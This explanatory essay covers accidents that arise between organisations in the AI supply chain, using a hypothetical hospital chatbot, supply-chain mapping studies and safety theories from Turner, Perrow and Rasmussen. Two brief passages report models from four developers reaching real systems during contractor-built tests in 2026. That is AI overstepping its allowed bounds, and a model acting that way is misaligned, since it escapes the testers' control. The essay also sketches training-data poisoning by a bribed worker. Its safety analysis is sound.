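# Accident causation across organisations in the AI supply chain

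## Accidents between organisations and who takes part in building an AI product

An AI product is usually the work of several organisations. One supplies the computing power, another trains the model, and others adapt it, test it, run it or offer it to the public. Researchers call this arrangement the AI supply chain. An accident is an unintended event that causes harm, and some accidents with AI products arise from the relations among these organisations, even though each did roughly what it had agreed to do. Safety engineers developed most of the ideas for explaining such accidents through work on spacecraft, ferries, aircraft and oil platforms.

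### A hospital chatbot

A hypothetical hospital wants a chatbot to answer discharged patients' questions about their medicines, and it buys the service from a medical software firm. The firm licensed a general-purpose model and trained it further on 20,000 question-and-answer pairs that a data company had paid pharmacists to write. The firm runs the model in a data centre rented from a cloud company, and the hospital's own programmers wrote the app that patients use.

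The original general-purpose model usually responded to a question about a painkiller with a question about what else the person was taking. The hospital's doctors liked this when they tried the model while choosing a supplier. But every question in the pharmacists' pairs came with the patient's medicine list at the top, so a good answer never needed to begin with a question. After the further training, the model answered at once. The software firm expected the hospital to send the list with each message. The hospital's app held the list, but the programmers had followed the privacy office's instruction to strip patient records from anything that left the hospital's network.

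A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot receives her message without her medicine list and replies with the ordinary adult dose. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. Four days later she is in the emergency department with a bleeding ulcer.

Every firm met its contract. The cloud company kept its machines running. The model developer delivered the model it had described, with an outside laboratory's test report. The pharmacists' answers were right. The software firm had promised at least 95 correct answers in 100 on an agreed test and delivered 97. Every question in that test included a medicine list. The hospital's programmers followed the privacy rule.

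### Handoffs and roles

In a handoff, one organisation passes a model, data, a computing service, a task or information to another. In the hospital case, two handoffs between the same two organisations went wrong. The hospital passed on messages without the medicine list, the software firm passed on a model that no longer prompted for one, and neither told the other.

Upstream means nearer the source of a component, and downstream means nearer its final use. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call an organisation upstream of another if its inputs make a material difference to what the other can do with AI. These positions are relative, so the software firm is downstream of the model developer and upstream of the hospital. They can also reverse. If the hospital sends its chat transcripts back for the next round of training, it supplies data to its own supplier.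 Such loops are common enough that Cen and colleagues draw the chain as a network.

| Role | What the organisation or person does | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Supplies chips or data-centre capacity for training or running models | The cloud company |
| Data supplier | Collects, writes or labels the data on which others train or test models | The data company |
| Model developer | Trains a general-purpose model that others build on | The maker of the original model |
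| Evaluator | Tests a model for its developer or for a government | The outside laboratory |
| Fine-tuner | Trains an existing model further for its own purpose | The medical software firm |
| Model host | Runs a model, its own or another's, and sells access to it | The medical software firm |
| Deployer | Puts a model to use in a product or service | The hospital |
| User | Puts questions or tasks to the product and receives the output | The patient |

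The software firm has two roles, which is common. Cen and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which is a research laboratory, a supplier of models and the deployer of a chatbot. Large cloud companies rent out machines and also train their own models. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) adds that one provider may appear at several points in a single chain, for instance by renting machines to both an AI service and the application that calls it. Holding two roles ought to make accidents less likely, because one organisation then has the information from both. As fine-tuner, the software firm knew that its model relied on the medicine list, and as host it received every message that lacked one. Whether anyone there connected these facts depends on how the firm runs its teams.

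Published schemes divide the chain differently and use different names for the roles. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) has a developer, a deployer who adapts the model to a particular use, and a user. Under that scheme, the software firm and the hospital could both count as the deployer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) places fine-tuning among "intermediaries" and would class the hospital as a user-facing provider. In the draft of the EU's AI Act that Cobbe and colleagues examined, "user" generally meant the customer of an AI service, which here is the hospital, not the patient. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, divide the chain more finely, separating those who create data or a model from those who only host it. The finer division is useful in a case like this one because the accident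 happened between the software firm and the hospital, and it can't be located there under a scheme that gives both the same role.

People may not know that they are users of an AI product. Sheh and Geappen describe a clinic tablet that receives a keyboard with AI-enhanced predictive text in a routine update. A doctor who fills in patient records on the tablet becomes such a user without choosing to.

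### Component, organisation or relation

An investigator could look for the cause of the patient's bleeding in a faulty component, in a failure inside one organisation, or in the relation between organisations. Each explanation leads to a different repair.

*Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson's book on safety engineering, defines a failure as a component's inability to perform its intended function, which its requirements specify. By this definition, nothing in the hospital case failed, although the chatbot gave dangerous advice and most people would first assume it was broken. The model was required to answer correctly when it received a medicine list, and it did.

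Leveson's own example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost during its descent. When its legs unfolded, they produced spurious signals, which was expected. The engineers who wrote the landing software understood such signals to mean touchdown, so the software shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as specified. She calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident, in which a part does not do its job.

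Blaming the component leads to the remedy of building a better one. But if the software firm had trained its model until it scored 99 on the agreed test instead of 97, the patient would still have bled, because the test included no question like hers. A defender of this explanation can reply that the test was wrong and that the real fault lay in the requirement. This reply has considerable merit, since Leveson traces nearly all the serious software accidents of the twenty years before her book to flawed requirements, and hardly any to coding errors. But somebody has to write the missing requirement, "ask if the list is absent", and neither organisation saw a need for it, because the software firm expected to receive the list and the hospital expected the software to ask if it was missing. Explaining the flawed requirement therefore also means examining the relation between the two organisations.

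Organisational explanations of accidents have a strong record. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, start from the premise that organisational factors play a part in almost all accidents. An investigator working from that premise would notice that the hospital's privacy office ordered a change to a medical product without asking a doctor, and that the staff who ran the software firm's service could see messages arriving without lists but did not tell the people who had trained the model. The hospital could require clinical sign-off for software changes, and the firm could have its two teams meet regularly. Either of these internal remedies might well have prevented this accident. But the hospital's sign-off protects only that hospital. The firm's next customer may strip out the list for some other reason, and the firm's teams can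 raise the alarm only if they know that the hospital has no other safeguard.

Explaining the accident by the relationship between the organisations means looking at what they supplied, assumed and told each other. A modest remedy is an interface agreement, a written statement of what each side supplies, assumes, checks and reports. The software firm would write down that its model needs a medicine list with every question, the hospital would write down that its app removes patient records, and each would read what the other wrote. This would have exposed the mismatch before the first patient logged in.

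It is hard to say how often accidents arise between organisations, but they are not isolated cases. In *The influence of interorganizational factors on offshore incidents*, Milch and Laumann reviewed 50 investigation reports from the Norwegian oil and gas industry, dated 2006 to 2016, and found 22 with contributing factors that arose between two or more companies. The recurring problems were unclear roles, poor assurance that the other company's staff had the right skills, weak quality control between companies, and breakdowns in communication. Milch and Laumann do not present 22 in 50 as a rate. They excluded reports with too little detail about these factors, and the regulator's investigation method does not specifically cover factors between companies, so its investigators may have missed some.

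The capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge, which killed 193 people, has the same pattern on a larger scale. In Leveson's account, which draws on an analysis by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, the ship was working an unfamiliar route. The ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the upper car deck at high spring tide, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. To keep to the schedule, the first officer left the deck before anyone had closed the bow doors, as was common practice, and the man responsible for closing them was asleep. The captain had no indicator light to show that they were open. The car deck had no dividers, so water ran freely across it. A sister ship had once made the same crossing with its doors open and arrived safely, so the open doors alone need not have sunk the ferry. The people who decided on ship design, harbour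 design, cargo and timetable each acted sensibly on what they knew, but none knew how their decisions affected the others'. Some of them worked for the same company, which suggests that the important boundaries are the limits of what people know, and that boundaries between firms are particularly hard to see across.

Most published examples of such accidents in AI products are still hypothetical. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh imagine an employee telling a workplace support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines, a bought-in service classifies the result as a mental health crisis, a third party's model writes a therapeutic reply, and his passing complaint ends up as a formal report. They argue that separate audits of the parts miss such effects, while an audit of the whole application may show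 that something went wrong but not why. The hospital case, though also invented, fits their argument, because the laboratory tested the original model and the software firm tested the fine-tuned one, but nobody tested what reached the patient.

An accident between organisations is an unintended event that causes harm and that a better handoff between the organisations would have prevented or made less severe. An accident can meet this definition even if someone was to blame, and even if faulty components and bad management both contributed.

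### Cause, blame and liability

That question is about causes, meaning anything whose change would have prevented the harm. The hospital could have sent the list, or typed a few dozen questions into its own app before launch. The software firm could have trained its model on some questions without lists, or told the hospital that the model no longer asked. Any one of these changes would probably have been enough. But this definition is too broad, because it also counts the cloud company's machines, without which there would have been no advice at all. Leveson narrows the causes with a rule from the injury researcher William Haddon, which excludes the cloud company. The rule is to put effort into the factors that are easiest to change, that would prevent the largest class of accidents and over which one has the most control, rather than argue over which cause was the most important.

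Blame is a moral judgement that somebody fell short of what others could fairly expect. It depends on what the person knew or could have found out, which in a supply chain is often little. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that a user knows best what the product is for, but the user may not know about weaknesses that somebody upstream has already found. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which an organisation cannot see. The programmer who stripped out the medicine list is easy to blame but had no way of knowing what the list was for.

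Leveson thinks an inquiry that sets out to assign blame tends to stop at the first suitable person. As an example of the consequences, she cites the China Airlines A300 that crashed at Nagoya in 1994, killing 264 people. After earlier incidents with the same type of aircraft, a bulletin had recommended a change to the flight control computers, but the change was not mandatory because nobody had labelled the computers a cause of those incidents. The airline concluded that the change was not urgent and postponed it until the computers next needed repair.

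Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying for it. Leveson writes that lawyers and insurers know accidents have many causes but settle on a proximate one for practical reasons, and that the choice may depend on who can pay or on what conduct a court wishes to discourage. Contracts also shift liability. Cobbe and colleagues found that providers of AI services use standard terms, which small customers cannot negotiate, to disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services. Under EU data protection law, the customer is likely to count as the party chiefly responsible for personal data and the provider as a subordinate acting on instructions, although the provider largely determines how the technology works. The EU's highest court has held that the facts outweigh the contract on such points, but someone has to bring the case. The hospital could therefore carry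 most of the legal duty for the data even though it has never been able to inspect the system's model.

Civil aviation keeps these questions apart by rule. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is prevention, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. Any proceedings on blame or liability must run separately, according to the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) from ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation. The separation is practical as well as logical, because people who fear a lawsuit say less. In the hospital case, the people who know the useful facts are a privacy officer, a programmer and two teams at a software firm, and all of them have something to lose by talking.

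### Deliberate attacks

Sheh and Geappen include malicious actors, inside or outside the organisations concerned, among the risks of the AI supply chain. This suits their aim of helping a buyer list everything that could affect a system's output. However, somebody intends the harm in an attack, so it is not an accident. It belongs with accidents between organisations only where a failed handoff allowed the harm.

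Suppose a bribed worker at the data company slips wrong doses into the pharmacists' answers. A colleague notices odd edits, but the contract lists no contact at the software firm, and the firm trains its model on the corrupted set. A working handoff would have stopped the harm, so this counts as an accident between organisations. If a thief instead breaks into the hospital's own server and rewrites the chatbot's replies, the hospital has a security problem that doesn't involve a handoff. Whether an event looks like an attack doesn't determine whether it counts. In the breaches of 2026, models from four developers reached real systems during tests that one contractor had built, and from the outside these breaches looked like ordinary intrusions.

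## Mapping who supplies what and who knows what

Anyone who has to explain an accident involving several organisations must first find out who took part and what passed between them. The usual tool is a diagram of the supply chain. It shows only what its maker chose to include, so a correct diagram of the hospital chatbot's supply chain can still leave out the missing medicine list.

### The chain as a graph

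In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) draw the chain as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point, or node, stands for a model or dataset and the organisation that owns it. An arrow, or edge, runs from one node to another if someone used the first to make the second. A node's ancestors are all the nodes that lead to it along the arrows. Hopkins and colleagues leave computing power to future work.

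In the hospital case, arrows run from the general-purpose model and the pharmacists' question-and-answer pairs to the fine-tuned model, and from the fine-tuned model to the hospital's app. This graph correctly shows how the chatbot was built, but it has no arrow for the patient's message, because a message passes through the finished model without creating a new one.

The graph is more useful for understanding why the chatbot stopped asking questions. Hopkins and colleagues describe four properties that tend to cause trouble, one of which is that AI components blend together. Nobody can take the fine-tuned model apart to see which behaviour came from which ancestor, and different ancestors could have produced the same result. An investigator needs a copy of the original model to tell whether it asked questions before it was trained on the pharmacists' pairs.

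Hidden interactions arise because an organisation knows the graph only up to a certain number of steps away. If the hospital can see one step, it knows about the fine-tuned model but not about the original model and the pairs that went into it, which are two steps away. The problem began with the pairs' effect on the original model.

Control is "dispersed" when someone upstream can make a change that an organisation cannot undo by changing its own part. By this definition, the hospital still had control over the danger because it could have sent the medicine list. It would have had no control if the software firm had closed the service.

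Graphs can also contain cycles, for example when the hospital's transcripts are returned for further training. The new model would be trained on thousands of questions without lists, each followed by an immediate answer, and would learn even more firmly not to ask for them.

### What gets lost along the arrows

Hopkins and colleagues studied how information degrades as it passes down a supply chain, using the example of a hiring tool that relies on several firms' models. A rejected applicant wants to know why. The explanation is a set of numbers that measure how much a slight change in each fact about the applicant would move the score. Each firm estimates these numbers for its own model by trying out small changes. The firm at the end of the chain can't practically do this for everyone else's models, so it multiplies its own estimate by those of its suppliers, using the chain rule from calculus.

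Every estimate contains some error. For a straight chain of *d* models, Hopkins and colleagues prove that the expected squared error at the end is at most

C^(d−1) × e + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2)),

where *e* is the error at the model furthest upstream, and *C* and *K* depend on how noisy the estimates are and how strongly the models react to their inputs. If *C* is 2 and the chain has five models, the limit is 16 times the original error plus 15 times *K*. They then simulated branching chains of small neural networks on artificial data. The longer and wider the chain, the less the combined explanation resembled one computed with access to every model. An applicant who followed the combined explanation also had to change more about herself before the decision flipped.

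Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the result should make people careful about passing any kind of information along a chain. The warning is reasonable, but the proof covers only explanations that firms multiply together. A sentence such as "this model needs a medicine list" can pass through five firms unchanged if each one forwards it.

Hopkins and colleagues' other study concerns design choices. They trained image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds, with the background standing in for a sensitive attribute such as race. Some of the base models had to satisfy a fairness rule. The researchers then fine-tuned the base models under various rules of their own, training over 10,000 models in all. The stricter the base model's rule, the less accurate the fine-tuned model was at a given level of fairness. The base model's rule also mattered more than the fine-tuner's. The fine-tuning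 changed only the last layer, so a firm that retrains the whole model may have more freedom. Still, a fine-tuner may be limited by someone else's choices, and a graph that records only "model supplied" doesn't show those limits.

### The hospital chain, handoff by handoff

A more useful map shows organisations as nodes, along with what passes between them while patients are using the product. For each handoff, it records what the receiver can inspect, who can change what is supplied without notice, and who can stop it.

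| Handoff | What passes | What the receiver can inspect | Who can change it without notice | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data company to software firm | 20,000 question-and-answer pairs | Every pair, but not the pharmacists' instructions | Nobody after delivery | The software firm, before training |
| Laboratory to model developer | A test report | The results, and the method if the laboratory describes it | Nobody after delivery | The developer, by delaying the release |
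| Model developer to software firm | A copy of the original model, with the report | The model's behaviour, but not its training data | Nobody, as long as the firm keeps its copy | The firm, or the developer by ending the licence |
| Cloud company to software firm | Computing time | Speed, outages and bills | The cloud company | Either company |
| Hospital to software firm | Patients' messages | Every message, but not what the app removed | The hospital's programmers | The hospital, or the firm by refusing incomplete messages |
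| Software firm to hospital | The chatbot's answers | The answers and a test score | The software firm | Either organisation |
| Hospital to patient | An answer on a screen | Only the answer | The hospital and the software firm | The hospital, or the patient by asking a doctor |

The software firm's staff could read every message from the patients, but when a message had no medicine list, they could not tell whether the patient took no medicines or the app had removed the list. The hospital's programmers could also change the messages' contents with any update to the app. The firm could have stopped the handoff by refusing messages without a list. If it had required a list in every message and accepted "none" as an entry, its staff could have distinguished the two cases.

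The hospital's doctors knew the chatbot only from their trial of the original model, which their patients never used. The software firm had changed the model since then and could change it again the next month. The test score did not show the change. The hospital could switch the chatbot off at any time but knew of no reason to. To find one, a doctor would have had to type her old trial questions into the new model, and again after each update.

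The handoff from the model developer looks safer, because the software firm holds its own copy of the model. Many firms instead send each request to a model on the developer's machines, and the entry under "who can change it without notice" would then be the developer. Cobbe and colleagues found that providers of such services reserve the right in their standard terms to change or withdraw the services at will. Two products that look identical on a drawing can therefore carry different risks.

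The entries to look for are those where one side can make a change that the other can't see, as with the messages and the answers. The cloud company can also change its machines without warning, but the software firm would at least notice an outage.

### Why the chain keeps moving

Even a careful table describes only some of the routes that data may take. Cobbe and colleagues note that a chain can differ each time it runs, because the output of one service may determine which service comes next. In their example, a camera service that detects a face sends the image to a second company for recognition, and the resulting name may trigger an alert in a third company's system. If the camera detects no face, the other two companies aren't involved. Similarly, if the hospital's app sends messages in Polish to a translation service first, a Polish speaker's question passes through one more company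 than an English speaker's, and a hospital that tests only in English won't test that company's service. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that the structure of a chain may become fully apparent only after it has produced its result. For an investigator, the record of a particular request is therefore more useful than a general diagram.

The links also change over months and years. In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues wrote that customers could reach OpenAI's commercial services only through Microsoft's cloud. Cen and colleagues' 2026 data include a link from OpenAI to Google Cloud, which also offers OpenAI's models. However, Cobbe and colleagues note that relations between two particular companies often last even when the full route varies. A map of direct suppliers therefore stays accurate longer than a map of complete routes.

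Most organisations can see only one or two steps along the chain. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report by Plexal, a British innovation company, and GCSCC, a cyber security centre at Oxford University, found that 78 per cent of participants in its workshop said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations, so it is weak evidence about companies in general. But the participants were interested enough in the subject to attend a workshop on it, so they probably know their suppliers better than most.

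Cobbe and colleagues consider some ways to see more of the supply chain. Providers could be required to ask customers who they are and what they intend to do, as banks do, but this would reveal only a step or two more of the chain. Engineers could track data as it moves between companies. In the EU, people have a right to know who received their personal data, but an organisation that doesn't know the recipients' identity is allowed to name just the kinds of recipient, so even the hospital's patients could not be sure of getting a complete list.

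Each organisation controls only its own part, so usually none of them controls the outcome, as in the hospital case. Cobbe and colleagues still see power as unevenly spread. A large provider depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on the provider for its whole product. The provider can then set the terms of the handoff without knowing anything about the hospital's privacy rule.

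### A map of the industry

Cen and colleagues have tried to map the industry from the outside. They searched Google month by month for news of partnerships and deals involving 36 large model providers, from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 documents who supplied, funded, owned, tested or otherwise dealt with whom. The resulting map includes about 9,700 organisations. For most of their analysis, they dropped those that appeared in fewer than three records, which left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

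Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links. The best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80 per cent of established ties between companies. Cen and colleagues also calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration that adds up the squares of all the shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration. This number is about 18 for chips and computing, where 740 companies take part, and about 28 for models, where 1,204 do. In the computing network, NVIDIA has links to 165 organisations outside its own cluster, against 48 for AMD, the next highest. These figures help to identify suppliers whose faults could reach many customers, but they don't measure the probability that those customers would fail together.

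These shares are based on the number of links, not money or volume, and they favour companies in the news. Cen and colleagues count each kind of link between two organisations once for every month in which a document mentions it. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI therefore counts 48 times, while a hospital's five-year contract that is announced once would count once. As Cen and colleagues acknowledge, starting from 36 model providers also makes those companies appear more central.

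They conclude that concentration is rising, but the trend is hard to read because the number of organisations in the data has also grown since the end of 2023. The share of the best-connected tenth grew over that period, which suggests rising concentration, but so did the equivalent number of equal-sized companies, which on its own would suggest falling concentration.

Cen and colleagues checked 50 random records against their sources. They confirmed 45 in full, could not check four, and found one that listed a completed investment as proposed. This is a good result for an automated method, but the check covers only links that the method found, and missed links are a greater concern for an investigator.

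### What maps leave out

Such a map would probably show very little of the hospital's supply chain. It would include the cloud company and the model developer if they were large. The data company would appear only if somebody had written about it publicly, and a single news story might not be enough to keep it in the analysis. The map omits private contracts, and the search behind it is biased towards documents in English.

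Subcontractors are especially easy to miss. Suppose the data company had hired an agency to find the pharmacists, and the agency had written the template that put a medicine list at the top of every question. The chatbot would then have learned not to ask for one because of a decision made by a business that neither the hospital nor the software firm had heard of. Plexal and GCSCC list outsourced data work among the supply chain's "grey zones" because errors in it become hard to trace once a developer has trained a model on the results.

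Free software usually comes without a purchase order, so a map based on purchasing records will not show it. Plexal and GCSCC add that programmers' build tools often fetch such software automatically from public collections. In 2022, attackers placed a malicious package in one of these collections with a name that imitated a real part of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. The package stole data from the computers of people who installed it. Staff also use AI tools that nobody approved. If a nurse pastes discharge notes into a public chatbot, the hospital has a new supplier that its purchasing department doesn't know about.

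Test suppliers can be left off the map for a different reason. A company mapping its own supply chain tends to start from the product and work back through everything that went into it. A test leaves nothing in the product, so the firm that built the test has no obvious place on the map. In the breaches of 2026, that firm was the supplier that all four developers had in common. Cen and colleagues do have a category for evaluation, and their data include Anthropic's work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test a model for nuclear risks.

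## Theories of why separate organisations fail together

A map shows which organisations took part in an accident, but to know what to ask them, an investigator needs some idea of how organisations that each do their job can cause harm together. Milch and Laumann point out that investigators' assumptions about causes influence what they look for, and so what they find. Of the 22 offshore reports in which Milch and Laumann identified causes between companies, only four listed such causes directly. In most of the others, they had to infer them.

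The best-known theories come from research on mines, railways, ships, nuclear plants and oil platforms. They differ on where failures start, so investigators who follow different theories will interview different people and ask for different documents.

### Warning signs that nobody puts together

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied the public inquiries into three disasters. In 1966, a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school at Aberfan in Wales and killed 116 children and 28 adults. In 1968, an express train hit a lorry carrying a 120-ton transformer over a newly installed automatic level crossing at Hixon in Staffordshire, and 11 people died. In 1973, a fire in the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man killed 50 people.

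*The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) treats all three disasters as failures of intelligence, meaning failures to gather and use information. The organisations held rigid beliefs about what was dangerous and neglected complaints from outsiders. Another problem, which Turner calls a decoy, also distracted them from the real one.

Barry Turner's account of a disaster starts long before anything goes wrong. According to the article *Barry Turner*, people begin with accepted beliefs about the world and its hazards, and with precautions that match those beliefs. During an "incubation period", events that don't fit the beliefs accumulate unnoticed until something sets off the disaster. Afterwards an inquiry recommends changes, and a danger that nobody could previously have described clearly becomes a recognised problem with a rule to address it.

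Boundaries between organisations help disasters to incubate because each organisation may hold only part of a warning. For example, to judge whether a slow, heavy lorry can safely use an automatic level crossing, someone has to compare the time the lorry needs to cross with the time the crossing allows before a train arrives. A haulier would normally know the first figure and a railway the second, and neither figure is alarming by itself.

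Milch and Laumann describe a 2015 case in which a pipe on a Norwegian offshore installation ruptured and leaked hydrocarbons. Engineers on other installations had solved similar vibration problems a few years earlier by reversing the control valves. The valve supplier's workshop in Bergen and several units of the operating company knew this, but the contractor that designed the new plant and the valve supplier's own engineering department did not. The contractor's staff told investigators that once an operator takes over a plant, they hear about its problems only if the guarantee is involved.

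In the hospital case, the mistaken belief was that the medicine list was sent with the question. Suppose some weeks before the accident, a patient had complained that the chatbot never asked about her other tablets. The hospital might have filed this with complaints about the app's small type. The software firm's staff, meanwhile, could see messages arriving without lists. Either fact would have been enough to prevent the accident if it had reached someone who knew the other.

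Hindsight makes this kind of theory look stronger than it is. Investigators know after a disaster which letters and complaints were important, but beforehand these were mixed in with many others that came to nothing. Three disasters also can't show how often similar signs lead to no disaster. A defender of the theory can answer that some of Turner's conditions are visible in advance. For example, before the launch, anybody at the hospital could have asked where a patient's complaint would go and whether the software firm would see it. Checking for these conditions can help prevent accidents, but it doesn't help estimate how likely they are.

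Turner's last stage may also be too optimistic. British football arguably changed its working practices very little after the disasters at Bolton in 1946, Ibrox in 1971, and Bradford and Heysel in 1985. Lessons are even harder to spread through a supply chain. The hospital could learn to send the medicine list while the software firm's other customers hear nothing about it.

### Complexity, coupling and high reliability

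The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Dulac and colleagues summarise it using two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly changes others. When a system has both properties, small failures combine unexpectedly, and their effects spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, or "normal", and that nobody should build them where an accident would have extremely serious consequences.

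Charles Perrow was particularly sceptical of backups. An extra safety device adds another part that can interact with the rest, and it encourages people to take more risks. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, causing part of the core to melt.

Milch, Laumann and Sætren (2014) apply Perrow's theory to oil platforms in *What inter-organizational factors are related to risk of major accidents*. Every additional company makes the system more complex, so the theory implies that major accidents will be extremely hard to avoid, and that the only ways to reduce the risk are to simplify the system or make its parts depend less on one another. Choularton (2001) reports a related idea from the sociologist Renate Mayntz that the failure of one institution can bring down a whole branching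 set of institutions.

The hospital chatbot has both of Perrow's properties. Its complexity comes from its training, in which thousands of correct answers removed a useful habit of asking questions. It is tightly coupled because each answer reaches the patient within seconds and nobody reads it first. Having a pharmacist check every answer would have loosened the coupling and probably kept the patient safe, but the patient would have waited until the next morning for a reply.

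Another group of researchers asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams, and called these "high reliability organisations". Milch and colleagues write that such organisations investigate small errors, resist simple explanations, pay close attention to current operations, prepare to recover from trouble and defer to whoever has the expertise. Accidents aren't inevitable if complex, tightly coupled organisations can work like this for decades.

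Dulac and colleagues reject this conclusion, mainly because they think the organisations in question are neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and carefully limits what passes between them. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting a mistake. The high-reliability researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a carrier can delay or divert its planes. They themselves wrote that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about their work. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, had over 4,000 components in its most critical categories, and at any time NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers that allowed it to fly with potential problems unresolved.

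Dulac and colleagues also dispute the definition of high reliability. Karlene Roberts, one of the high-reliability researchers, proposed counting the times an organisation could have failed catastrophically and did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count reaches tens of thousands. They reply that almost any hazardous organisation passes this test, because one can imagine a catastrophe at every second of the day. They would instead compare accident rates for the same activity, and they note that the rate for aircraft carrier landings is relatively high.

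These criticisms are strong, though Leveson co-wrote the paper and uses it to promote her own method, STAMP. A defender of high-reliability research could also interpret the facts about air traffic control differently. People divided the sky into sectors and decided exactly what one controller must tell the next when an aircraft crosses between them. If this explains the good record, the researchers found something valuable about handoffs, even if they credited the wrong feature of the organisation.

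Some of the other advice is risky when applied between organisations. On the aircraft carriers, the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, and anyone who notices a problem is responsible for it until somebody solves it. Dulac and colleagues object that this works only in loosely coupled systems, because elsewhere a sensible local action may conflict with somebody else's decision. The hospital's privacy office acted much as the sailors are supposed to when it noticed that patient records were leaving the network, took charge of the problem and solved it.

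High-reliability researchers also recommend backups, for people as well as machines. Dulac and colleagues answer with a Lockheed L-1011 that took off from Miami and lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off three newly installed oil plugs. Having three engines protected the aircraft from a random fault in one, but not from a maintenance mistake repeated on all three. Similarly, if the hospital had paid a second laboratory to test the chatbot, and that laboratory had also put a medicine list at the top of every question, the second test would have increased the hospital's confidence in the chatbot without making the chatbot safer.

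Agreement on safety, another recommended practice, is harder to reach when people work for different companies. Dulac and colleagues quote an account of NASA's contractors, who worked alongside its employees. A contractor's engineer who reports bad news may lose the firm its main customer, and may lose her own place in that customer's organisation. An investigator should therefore ask whether the people who could see a problem worked for a company that would have suffered from reporting it.

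Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow overlooks every engineering remedy except backups. Designers can remove a hazardous material, slow the spread of a fault, or fit an interlock, a device that blocks an action until conditions are safe. They can also limit the damage without predicting its cause, as shipbuilders do by fitting lifeboats. An interlock for the chatbot could refuse any message that lacks a medicine list, and it would work whether the list was missing because of a privacy rule, a software update or a patient's typing error.

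Perrow's later writing softens the disagreement. Choularton quotes a 1999 passage in which Perrow says that the pursuit of speed, volume and efficiency has increased complexity and coupling unnecessarily. If so, designers can presumably undo some of the increase, but someone would have to give up the benefits. Dulac and colleagues accept that tight coupling often brings efficiency, and that how much risk to take in return is partly a moral and political decision. In a supply chain, one company may gain the efficiency while another company's customers bear the risk.

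Dulac and colleagues also criticise both theories for equating safety with preventing failures, even though parts that work as specified can still cause an accident together, as they did on the Mars Polar Lander. Operators can also contribute to an accident by doing what they were trained to do, as at Three Mile Island. In other cases, operators have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures.

### Local savings and the drift towards danger

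*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains accidents by the ordinary pressure to save money and effort. Rasmussen pictures people at work as moving within a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers push activity away from economic failure, and workers look for ways to make their tasks easier. Both pressures move the work towards the safety limit.

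The movement is rarely deliberate. Local conditions vary, so people constantly make small changes to how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. As they adapt, they can discover which methods take less effort, while managers usually make clear which ones cost less. Over time, the whole organisation drifts towards cheaper and easier methods. Rasmussen adds that people practically never follow instructions to the letter, because whoever wrote them couldn't foresee every situation. Civil servants can even strike by following every rule. It is therefore easy to find someone who broke a rule after an accident.

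Safety margins do not stop the drift, because dangerous systems usually have several independent defences, and nothing visible happens when one lapses while the others hold. How far one person can safely go therefore depends on whether other people, often in other organisations, have kept up their own defences. Suppose the software firm stops reviewing its message logs to save money, because it assumes that hospitals test their apps before launch. The hospital shortens its tests because it assumes that the firm reviews its logs. Either saving would have been fairly safe on its own.

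Rasmussen's example of separate organisations failing together is the shipping industry, and it draws on reports of accidents with supertankers and car ferries. The market was depressed in the 1980s, and competition weakened the insurers and national authorities that might have restrained shipowners. The owners also influenced the classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and inspect them. Owners and societies worked together and didn't keep legislators properly informed. Designers and shipyards relied on established practice while ships were changing quickly, and captains received too little guidance about what their ships could safely do. No single decision explains the accidents, and most of the people involved had probably never met.

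Rasmussen considers the event that triggers an accident relatively unimportant. If the ferry's crew at Zeebrugge had closed the bow doors that day, he would expect some other small variation to have caused an accident later. He concluded from court reports on Zeebrugge, the chemical plants at Bhopal and Flixborough, and the Chernobyl reactor that all four accidents followed a gradual migration under pressure to cut costs in a competitive environment. Chernobyl fits this explanation less well because the Soviet plant had no commercial competitors, although production targets can have a similar effect.

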